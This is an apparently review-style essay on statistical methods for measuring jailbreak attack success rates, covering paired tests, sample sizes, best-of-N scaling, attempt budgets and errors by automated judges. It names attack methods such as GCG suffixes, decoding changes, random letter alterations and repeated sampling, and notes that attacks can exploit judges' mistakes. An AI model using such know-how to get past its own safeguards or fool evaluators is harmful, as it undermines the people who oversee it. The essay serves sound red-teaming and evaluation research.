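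Methods that allow for clustering also become unreliable when there are few clusters. With ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. On a coding benchmark, similar intervals for 40 tasks contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one. Data from one template can't show how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The adjusted intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time when the problems came from few templates or projects. Using this method for attacks would require published results from earlier tests with a template label on each prompt.

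### Two attacks on the same prompts

If two attacks use the same base prompts, comparing the results prompt by prompt is usually more precise than comparing the two overall rates. Some requests are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

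where *r* is the correlation between the two attacks' results. The higher the correlation, the smaller the standard error.

Suppose a researcher tries attacks A and B on the same 100 prompts:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A test that treats the 50% and 40% success rates as coming from separate sets of prompts gives a p-value of 0.16. McNemar's test uses only the 20 prompts on which exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks were equally effective, the successful one would be equally likely to be A or B on each of these prompts, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be 0.041. McNemar's test therefore suggests, from the same data, that A is better.

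This exact version of the test is slightly too cautious in small samples. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.027 here. For the size of the difference, he recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of differing prompts and two to the total before applying the normal formula. The interval here runs from 1 to 19 points, so A may be only slightly better than B.

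Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired comparisons because it was the most reliable in their simulations with few questions. In Arawjo's later simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, and the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 questions. Arawjo develops a software package that uses the Bonett–Price interval by default, but he has published the simulation code, so others can check the result.

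Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to more than two attacks. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare attacks written by different language models, and also reported a Wilson interval for each success rate, such as 1.79% to 3.38% for a rate of 2.47%. Neither test accounts for shared templates, so a dataset with many near-duplicates needs the clustered version of the paired standard error. A study that compares many pairs of attacks must also correct for the number of tests.

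### How many prompts a comparison needs

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, at the 5% significance level. For two separate groups of independent prompts, with one response each, the number needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / (p_A − p_B)²

This formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or 385 prompts in each group, to tell a 40% success rate from a 50% one. A version that matches the usual test more exactly gives 388. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, so telling 45% from 50% takes about 1,560 per group.

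According to Beyer and colleagues, commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 100 prompts in each group, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 40% and 50%. A significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because the observed gap has to be about 14 points to reach significance. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will contain differences that shrink when someone repeats the study.

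Testing both attacks on the same prompts means fewer prompts are needed. If the attacks' results differ on 20% of prompts, as with A and B, about 150 prompts are enough. Collecting several responses to each prompt can also help. With 198 questions and scores that vary widely between responses, Miller calculates that going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

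A comparison needs more prompts when they share templates. With a design effect of 5.5, each group in the unpaired comparison needs about 2,100 prompts from 210 templates. A researcher with only 50 templates cannot make up for the missing ones by writing more variants of each.

### A developer's claim, tested on public data

In 2024, Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 model was better than existing models in two ways: it refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the public datasets in that paper supported both halves of the claim for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a published figure. (Both models date from 2024, so the numbers illustrate the statistics, not current safety.)

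| Dataset | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StrongREJECT* (harmful requests) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The public data on harmless requests are inconclusive. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, which is compatible with no improvement or a substantial one. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original finding sound because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets, but outside researchers cannot repeat those tests.

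Their test treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. If all 18 of o1's mistakes were on prompts that Claude also got wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002. If the models never erred on the same prompt, it would give about 0.18. Calculating the actual p-value requires both models' results on each prompt.

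The clear advantage in the table on harmful requests depends on an automated judge. Guan and colleagues also had people grade the responses, and on those grades o1 scored 92% and Claude 90%. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.38 for that difference.

### Hierarchical models

A clustered standard error corrects the uncertainty of a single average. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates the variation at every level of the data together. For an attack dataset, it might be

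log( p / (1 − p) ) = overall level + template effect + request effect

where *p* is the probability of success for one template combined with one harmful request. The model assumes that the template effects come from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data, and does the same for the requests. This suits studies that try every template on every request, where two results can be related because they share either one.

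The conference talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* recommends models of this general kind in reply to Miller, whose paper it calls "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards institute NIST, make a similar case in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Their models divide the variation in scores among its sources and estimate each question's difficulty. On an attack dataset, the same analysis could show whether success depends more on the template or on the request.

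The Bayesian version starts with a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. For a single rate with a uniform prior, k successes in n prompts give an updated distribution of Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). With no successes in 100 prompts, its upper 95% limit is 2.9%, almost the same as the limit without a prior.

The main benefit with small samples is that templates with little data borrow information from the others. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues use, each template's success rate comes from a beta distribution with mean θ, and a number *d* measures how similar the templates are. A template with *k* successes in *n* prompts then has an estimated rate of

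(dθ + k) / (d + n)

Suppose θ is 30% and *d* is 4. A template that succeeded on all three of its prompts gets an estimate of (1.2 + 3) / 7, or 60%, because three successes could easily be luck. One that succeeded on 30 out of 30 gets 92%. Both have a raw rate of 100%, and ranking templates by raw rate tends to put barely tested ones at the top. In practice θ and *d* are unknown, so the model estimates them from all the templates and includes their uncertainty in its intervals.

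In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only this model had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data. The comparison favoured the model, however, because the researchers generated the data from the same distributions that the model assumes. When they changed the distribution of true rates, the model's coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal interval.

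The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a software framework for fitting such models to data with several levels, such as repeated responses to questions within subject areas. Arawjo cautions that models with several levels are hard to fit to small samples. Even with such a model, three templates provide almost no information about how much templates differ, so the interval for a new template depends largely on the prior. Reporting the results under two or three reasonable priors would show how much the choice of prior matters.

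### Errors that no interval includes

An interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the researcher drew more prompts in the same way and judged the responses by the same rule. It doesn't include error from drawing the wrong prompts or using an inaccurate judge. Beyer and colleagues therefore expect the true uncertainty about real-world robustness to be much larger than their interval of 42% to 58%. Kaur likewise requires more than a sufficient sample size. The prompts must also represent those the model will receive in use, and its good behaviour must extend beyond the specific prompts in the test.

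A larger sample can make such an error harder to notice. Suppose an attack's true success rate among real users is 20%, but a benchmark contains so many easy requests that the rate there is 30%. With 100 benchmark prompts, a 95% interval would include 20% about two times in five. With 1,000 prompts, the interval would run from about 27% to 33% and would almost never include 20%. A judge that wrongly counts one in eight failed attacks as successes would also raise the measured rate from 20% to 30%, with the same narrow interval, even if the prompts were a perfect sample of real use.

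## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even if each has a narrow interval, because they can estimate different quantities. For example, one may be the chance that a single response to a request is harmful, while the other is the chance that at least one of several hundred responses is. Chouldechova and colleagues describe what a study must specify for its ASR to estimate a definite quantity, and what two ASRs must have in common for the difference between them to be evidence about attacks or models.

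### Four choices behind every rate

In their account, four choices fix the estimand:

- the success criterion, which settles which responses count as undesirable
- the distribution of goals, meaning the population that the base prompts represent
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and whether the attack was developed on the target model or on another one
- the rule of aggregation, which turns verdicts on single responses into one verdict per base prompt

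The judge and the dataset are only practical stand-ins for the success criterion and the distribution of goals.

A meaningful comparison must meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands are worth comparing. If the researchers in the imaginary clinical trial had measured survival over three years on the standard treatment but only two on the new one, adding patients would not make the comparison meaningful, since more people survive two years than three. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measures its estimand. A trial that lost track of the patients who died would fail this condition even if both groups had the same follow-up. A red-teaming study fails it if many of its "harmful" prompts are harmless, or if its judge errs more often on one model's responses than on another's.

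Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if they were measured with the same procedure. For example, a developer may rerun a benchmark on a new version of a model that has since been trained on that benchmark. Rates measured with different procedures can sometimes be compared. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxicity.

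Comparisons between risk categories are often incoherent. Studies report that a model is more vulnerable to, say, adult content than to hate speech without checking that the prompts in the two categories are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in the other. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category came from actual use, because the gap would then be the difference in how often real requests of each kind succeed.

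The aggregation rule alone can produce very different numbers from the same responses. Suppose a researcher tries five attack templates on ten base prompts, with one response each, and ten of the 50 responses succeed:

| Rule | Count | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 10 of 50 responses | 20% |
| Best single template | 4 of 10 prompts | 40% |
| Any template | 7 of 10 prompts | 70% |

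Papers use the names of these rules inconsistently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rate in which a different attack can succeed on each prompt, as in the last row, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the success rate of the best single template.

The best template's success rate also needs to be measured on prompts that weren't used to choose it, because selecting the highest observed rate biases the result upward. If all five templates had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent, the highest observed rate on ten prompts would still average about 35%.

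### One response against 392

The main example in the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang and colleagues' method, Generation Exploitation, varies the decoding configuration and leaves the prompt unchanged. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix to add to each prompt. On a Llama 2 chat model, they reported attack success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

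For Generation Exploitation, they collected eight responses from each of 49 configurations, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. This gave only slightly lower rates than counting a prompt as a success if the judge accepted any of its responses. The 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, the share of prompts on which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and judged a single response to the final suffix, so the 0.31 is a one-shot ASR.

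If each response succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.01 and *N* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98. A prompt that succeeds once in a hundred tries almost always counts as a success under the any-of-392 rule. If every response to every prompt had the same chance of success, a 0.56% chance would produce an ASR@392 of 0.89. The method with the higher reported rate could therefore have a success rate per response more than 50 times lower than the other method's.

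This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. A fairer test would give GCG the same number of chances, for instance by counting a success if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps works. GCG's success rate under that test can't be calculated from the two published rates. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the ASR ambiguously and that the released code often left out its calculation, so readers may be unable to tell that two rates were calculated by different rules.

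### What repetition alone achieves

In their rerun of the Generation Exploitation experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues calculated both a one-shot ASR and an ASR@49 for each configuration. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 at most settings, but the ASR@49 rose steadily with temperature, the main setting for how randomly a model picks its words. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the configuration does matter there to some extent.

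The average can stay flat while ASR@49 climbs because the prompts' individual probabilities change. At low temperatures, most prompts either succeed nearly every time or never. At higher temperatures, many of the reliable successes become less reliable, and many prompts that never succeeded start to succeed occasionally. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts:

| Setting | Success probability of each prompt | One-shot ASR | ASR@49 |
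|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 20 prompts at 100%, 80 at 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 20 prompts at 80%, 80 at 5% | 20% | 94% |

A prompt with a 5% chance of success per response has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses. For a given one-shot ASR, ASR@49 (the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 responses) is highest when all prompts are equally vulnerable and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds. With a one-shot ASR of 20%, ASR@49 can be anything from 20% to nearly 100%, so converting one rate into the other requires the results for individual prompts.

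Any attack scored on many attempts has to beat the baseline of repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, but gave the plain prompts only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best attack had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

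This comparison is suggestive, but it has flaws of its own. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 prompts ask for nothing harmful. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, so some responses that the judge accepted may have been incoherent. A later experiment makes this concern more concrete. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to the same model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one response per request, none of the 50 had succeeded. With 100 responses, the result depended on the judge:

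| Judge | ASR@100 |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier released by Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's grading instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

Chouldechova and colleagues obtained their 83% with the same classifier that gave 80%, so their figure probably overstates how often repetition produced real help. Even the lowest estimate supports their main point, though, because repetition took the plain requests from no successes to roughly 40% or 50% without any attack. A fair baseline uses the same settings, judge and number of responses as the attack, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the single-response baseline next to it. The difference between the two baselines then shows the effect of the extra attempts, and the difference between the attack and the repeated baseline shows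 the effect of changing the prompt.

### A formula for repeated attempts

To calculate ASR@N for a whole dataset, a researcher needs to know how the success probability θ varies between prompts. The chance that a prompt resists all *N* attempts is (1 − θ)ᴺ, so

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ]

where E[ ] is the average over prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and whose mean is α/(α + β). Multiplying that expression by (1 − θ)ᴺ only changes β to β + *N*, so the average has an exact solution:

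ASR@N = 1 − [ β/(α+β) ] × [ (β+1)/(α+β+1) ] × … × [ (β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1) ]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt on a prompt fails, given that all earlier attempts on it have failed. With α = 1 and β = 9, the factors are 9/10, 10/11, 11/12 and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, so ASR@N = 1 − 9/(9 + N). The one-shot ASR is 10%, ASR@10 is 53% (10/19) and ASR@100 is 92% (100/109). The chance of success falls from 1/10 on the first attempt to 1/11 on the second, because the prompts on which the first attempt failed are harder on average.

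The next table compares this distribution with two others that have the same one-shot ASR:

| Distribution of θ | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| α = 1, β = 9 | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |

In the last row, most prompts are close to 0% and a few are close to 100%, so extra attempts add much less.

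For large *N*, the share of prompts that resist every attempt shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), a pattern called a power law. A larger α therefore means that risk grows faster with more attempts. (The paper remarks at one point that a small α means rapid growth, which contradicts its own formula.)

The same pattern can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. One adds suffixes written by a trained model, and the other randomly alters the letters of the request. Their fitted distributions have α = 0.16 and a mean of 27% for the suffix attack, and α = 0.37 and a mean of 15% for the letter attack. The suffix attack succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the letter attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for the suffix attack and 93% for the letter attack.

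Their method, SABER, uses the power law to predict ASR@N from a smaller experiment. It has three steps:

1. Collect *n* responses to each prompt, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
2. Measure ASR@n directly from the same responses.
3. Calculate ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and the fitted α is 0.3. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of unbroken prompts by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50. That share falls from 40% to 20%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 80%. Because the prediction starts from a measured rate, it is less sensitive to errors in β and to departures from the beta distribution.

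Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 *HarmBench* prompts, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 responses per prompt for each of the 12 combinations to find the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 responses per prompt. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but its table of results supports 1.66.) The 100 samples are per prompt, so each combination needs 15,900 responses, a tenth of what measuring ASR@1000 directly would take.

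The baseline was easy to beat because its forecast of ASR@1000 is practically the same as the measured ASR@100. It estimates each prompt's θ as the share of its 100 responses that succeeded, then calculates 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. The result is zero for a prompt with no successes and almost one for a prompt with at least one. The baseline's error of 12 points is therefore about how much the rates rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and SABER did better because it allows for that rise. SABER's largest error was six points, and it predicted too low a rate in nine of the 12 combinations.

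### Prompts that may never succeed

A beta distribution gives no prompt a probability of exactly zero, so it implies that every prompt succeeds eventually. Some prompts may never succeed, for example because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. If a share π of prompts can never succeed and the rest follow a beta distribution, then

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (ASR@N for the other prompts)

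and the rate levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

The data rarely show which version is right. A prompt with a success probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 responses, so it usually looks the same as a prompt with a probability of zero. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts have produced no success in 100 responses each. If none of the 40 can succeed, ASR@1000 will be 60%. If each has a success probability of 0.1%, about 24 of them will succeed at least once in the next 900 responses, and ASR@1000 will be about 84%. Both forecasts fit the first 100 responses per prompt, so telling them apart requires more responses to the 40 prompts.

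This assumption matters less in practice when α is small, because many prompts then have a success probability close to zero. For the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where α = 0.16, the power law implies that raising ASR from 75% to 99% would take about 500 billion attempts per prompt.

Feng and colleagues also tested the beta assumption directly. Goodness-of-fit tests found no significant departure from it in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have more prompts that nearly always or nearly never succeeded than a beta distribution predicts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a beta distribution with extra weight at zero to their own data. It underestimated even the measured ASR@100, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that ASR@N follows a clean power law, and links the departure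 to the limited size of the prompt sets. If every prompt in a finite set can succeed, then once *N* is large enough for even the hardest one to succeed, the remaining failures disappear much faster than a power law predicts.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that a prompt's probability of success doesn't change. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account is suspended after 20 refusals will do worse. SABER is therefore a reasonable way to extend a curve tenfold for a similar attack on the same prompts, which is as far as its main test went. The fitted α applies to only one combination of attack, model, judge and dataset, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so any other combination needs a new estimate.

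### Matching the attempt budgets

An attack's attempt budget is the number of attempts it gets per prompt, and changing it can reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, an open model from 2023. One uses a fixed fictional scenario, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. The scenario attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of the 50 requests. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches per request, with up to 25 responses in total, and succeeded on 64%. When they then limited each attack to five responses per request, the scenario attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

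The choice of 50 requests alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 32 and 50 points, but the researchers ran each version only once and don't claim statistical significance. The budget may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack's searches also fell from five to one when its responses fell from 25 to five. The scenario attack's rise also shows how much the requests differ, because five attempts would have raised its rate to 85% if every request had had the same 32% chance of success per attempt.

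Two attacks can use the same number of responses but need different resources. The rewriting attack also calls a model to rephrase each request and check for refusals, and GCG needs access to the target's internal calculations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these model calls and the rules for stopping early along with the number of responses, and plotting success against the budget instead of giving one rate.

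When attempts are repeated draws under fixed conditions, a study that saves the verdict on every response can produce that curve without new experiments. If *k* of a prompt's *n* responses succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes a success is

1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Feng and colleagues credit this formula to Chen and colleagues, who used it to test models that write code. With three successes in 100 responses, the chance for a budget of ten is 27%. Averaging over prompts gives ASR@10, so a researcher with 100 responses per prompt can compare an attack with one that had only ten. The formula works only for budgets up to *n*. It also doesn't apply to a search in which each attempt builds on the last, because a random selection of its steps is not what a shorter search would have produced.

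Another option is to fix the success rate and report the number of attempts per prompt needed to reach it. In three of the combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, reaching an ASR of 95% took 223, 320 and 484 attempts per prompt. SABER's predictions from 200 responses per prompt were 197, 382 and 466. This measure is easy to understand, but it is undefined for an attack whose success rate levels off below the target.

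### Persistent attackers and ordinary users

The argument for any-success rates is that a determined attacker needs only one success and can automate the attempts. A one-shot success rate of zero on 50 requests would have poorly predicted what such an attacker could get from Llama 2 with 100 tries. ASR@N is the right measure for a claim that someone who wants a particular piece of harmful information will get it within *N* tries.

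*N* has to match the number of attempts that the attacker has the resources to make and the service allows. An ASR@1000 is irrelevant if the provider blocks an account after ten refusals and new accounts are hard to get. The attacker also has to recognise a success. In a study, the judge finds the one good response among hundreds. A person who asks for working code can test each answer, but someone who can't tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense gains much less from 100 answers if only one is right.

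One-shot rates suit claims about how often ordinary use produces harmful responses. If people send 10,000 different harmful requests to a service, once each, and the one-shot ASR for requests of that kind is 2%, they will receive about 200 harmful responses. An ASR@100 of 50% on the same requests would not give this number, because the one-shot rate could be less than 1% or close to 50%.

The one-shot rate also applies to an attacker who doesn't mind which request succeeds. Feng and colleagues show that if each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − ASR@1)ᴺ, regardless of how θ varies between prompts. With a one-shot ASR of 10%, ten different requests give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts at a single randomly chosen request give only a 26% chance under the distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. A company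 worried about any embarrassing output therefore faces a higher risk than one worried about a specific dangerous request.

The same improvement can look large by one measure and small by another. Suppose a new safeguard cuts every harmful request's chance of success from 2% to 1%. Ordinary users will receive half as many harmful responses. ASR@100 falls from 87% to 63%, but ASR@1000 stays above 99.9%. An attacker who needed 35 attempts for an even chance of success now needs 69.

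## How do errors by automated judges distort the results?

Most studies use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. The measured success rate depends heavily on who or what judges the responses. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, it ranged from about 42% to 100% for the same repeated plain requests.

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as one. Suppose a share *a* of the responses are real successes. The judge marks a fraction TPR of these as successes, along with a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − *a*. With one response per prompt, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is therefore

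expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

A judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% overstates low attack success rates (ASRs) and understates high ones. If the true rate is 2%, the expected measured ASR is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false. If the true rate is 90%, the expected measured ASR is 81.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias changes direction at a true rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third here. Attacks on well-defended models usually have low true rates, so false positives matter most there.

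### Equal accuracy, different scores

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that are equally vulnerable and whose responses the judge classifies with equal accuracy:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. B would appear less safe, although the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

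Judges' error rates vary across systems and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a safe response characteristic of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that confuse a model with strings of odd characters may also produce more rambling or invented answers, which common judges tend to count as successes. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had accepted responses made up only of special markers, such as end-of-text, and filtered these out.

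If the error rates are the same for both systems, the ranking is correct on average but the gap shrinks:

expected difference in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, actual rates of 50% and 20% would appear as 60% and 42%, and the gap between them would appear as 18 points instead of 30.

### False positives add up over many responses

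If a prompt counts as a success when any of its responses succeeds, a single false positive from the judge is enough to count a failed prompt as a success. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of 100 harmless responses as a success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the errors were completely correlated within prompts, a judge might err on every response to 1% of the prompts and never on the rest. False positives would then add only one point to the measured rate, no matter how many responses the researcher collected. The real effect lies between that one point and the 63 points that independent errors would add, and estimating it requires human labels on several responses per prompt.

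Some attacks also select for the judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues used a scoring model to choose the one response per prompt that the judge saw. They trained this model in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source, so a harmless response that fooled the scoring model was more likely than most to fool the judge as well. An attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search could go further and optimize for text that the judge misclassifies.

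### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 random requests from *HarmBench* and ran five attacks, including plain repeated requests, on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Labellers rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A response that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

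On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the judges performed close to chance. The *HarmBench* judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, for example, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, and random scores would give 0.5.

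The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, had the highest measured attack success rate (ASR). The researchers then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of recorded successes that humans confirmed. After this correction, Best-of-N had the lowest ASR.

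### What the human labels can show

The researchers selected the 6,642 responses by running another judge, based on StrongREJECT, over all the attack outputs and having people label only those it marked as harmful. This saved much work, since most attack attempts end in a refusal, but it introduced verification bias. The labels can be used to measure StrongREJECT's precision, but not any judge's accuracy over all responses.

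The precision was low. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (21.6%) as harmful. The paper gives 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but it appears to have swapped the two. It also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, which fits the counts. The 21.6% figure depends on how many responses came from each attack and model, so it would not apply to a study with a different mix.

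An invented example shows how little the near-chance accuracy reveals about all responses. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful, and a first judge sorts them like this:

| | Marked harmful | Marked harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Really harmless | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |

The judge is right on 90% of the responses, but only 270 of the 1,240 it marked harmful are actually harmful, a precision of 22%. If people label only those 1,240 responses and then keep equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, the judge's accuracy on that sample will be exactly 50%, because it marked all of them harmful.

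A second judge might mark as harmful 90% of the harmful responses, 80% of the 970 harmless ones that the first judge got wrong, and 2% of the other harmless ones. It too would be right on 90% of all responses, but on only 55% of the balanced sample. The claim in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges do little better than a coin flip therefore holds for responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, rightly or wrongly.

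The study provides good evidence that judges share mistakes. A judge with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and errors unrelated to StrongREJECT's would have been right on about 90% of the balanced sample. The four judges were right far less often, so they probably accept many of the same harmless responses.

The filter limits two other findings. The researchers conclude that judges inflate attack success rates, but without labels for responses marked harmless, their correction could only lower a rate. They also found that human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks searched for better prompts, but acknowledge that this was probably partly because the filter removed most refusals from the early steps. Labelling a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT filtered out would provide an estimate of how many successes it missed.

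### Why other studies report high agreement

Many papers report that their judge agrees with people about 90% of the time. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process speech, publishes the full counts for 500 responses. The judge and the human labellers agreed that 183 were unsafe and 271 were safe. The judge wrongly marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones.

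*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked a set-up with three automated evaluators on 600. The table shows what the error rates in each study would do to two true success rates:

| Study | Agreement | Successes missed | Failures marked as successes | ASR if the true rate is 10% | ASR if the true rate is 60% |
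|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 91% | 2% | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| *Safe in the Future* | 87% | about 13% | about 13% | 21% | 57% |
| Timm and colleagues | 89% | 24% | 2% | 10% | 47% |

The three judges have similar agreement with people, but at a true rate of 10%, the first would report double that rate and the third would report it almost exactly. At a true rate of 60%, the first would report slightly too high a rate and the third would be 13 points too low. A judge's TPR and FPR should therefore be reported alongside its agreement with people.

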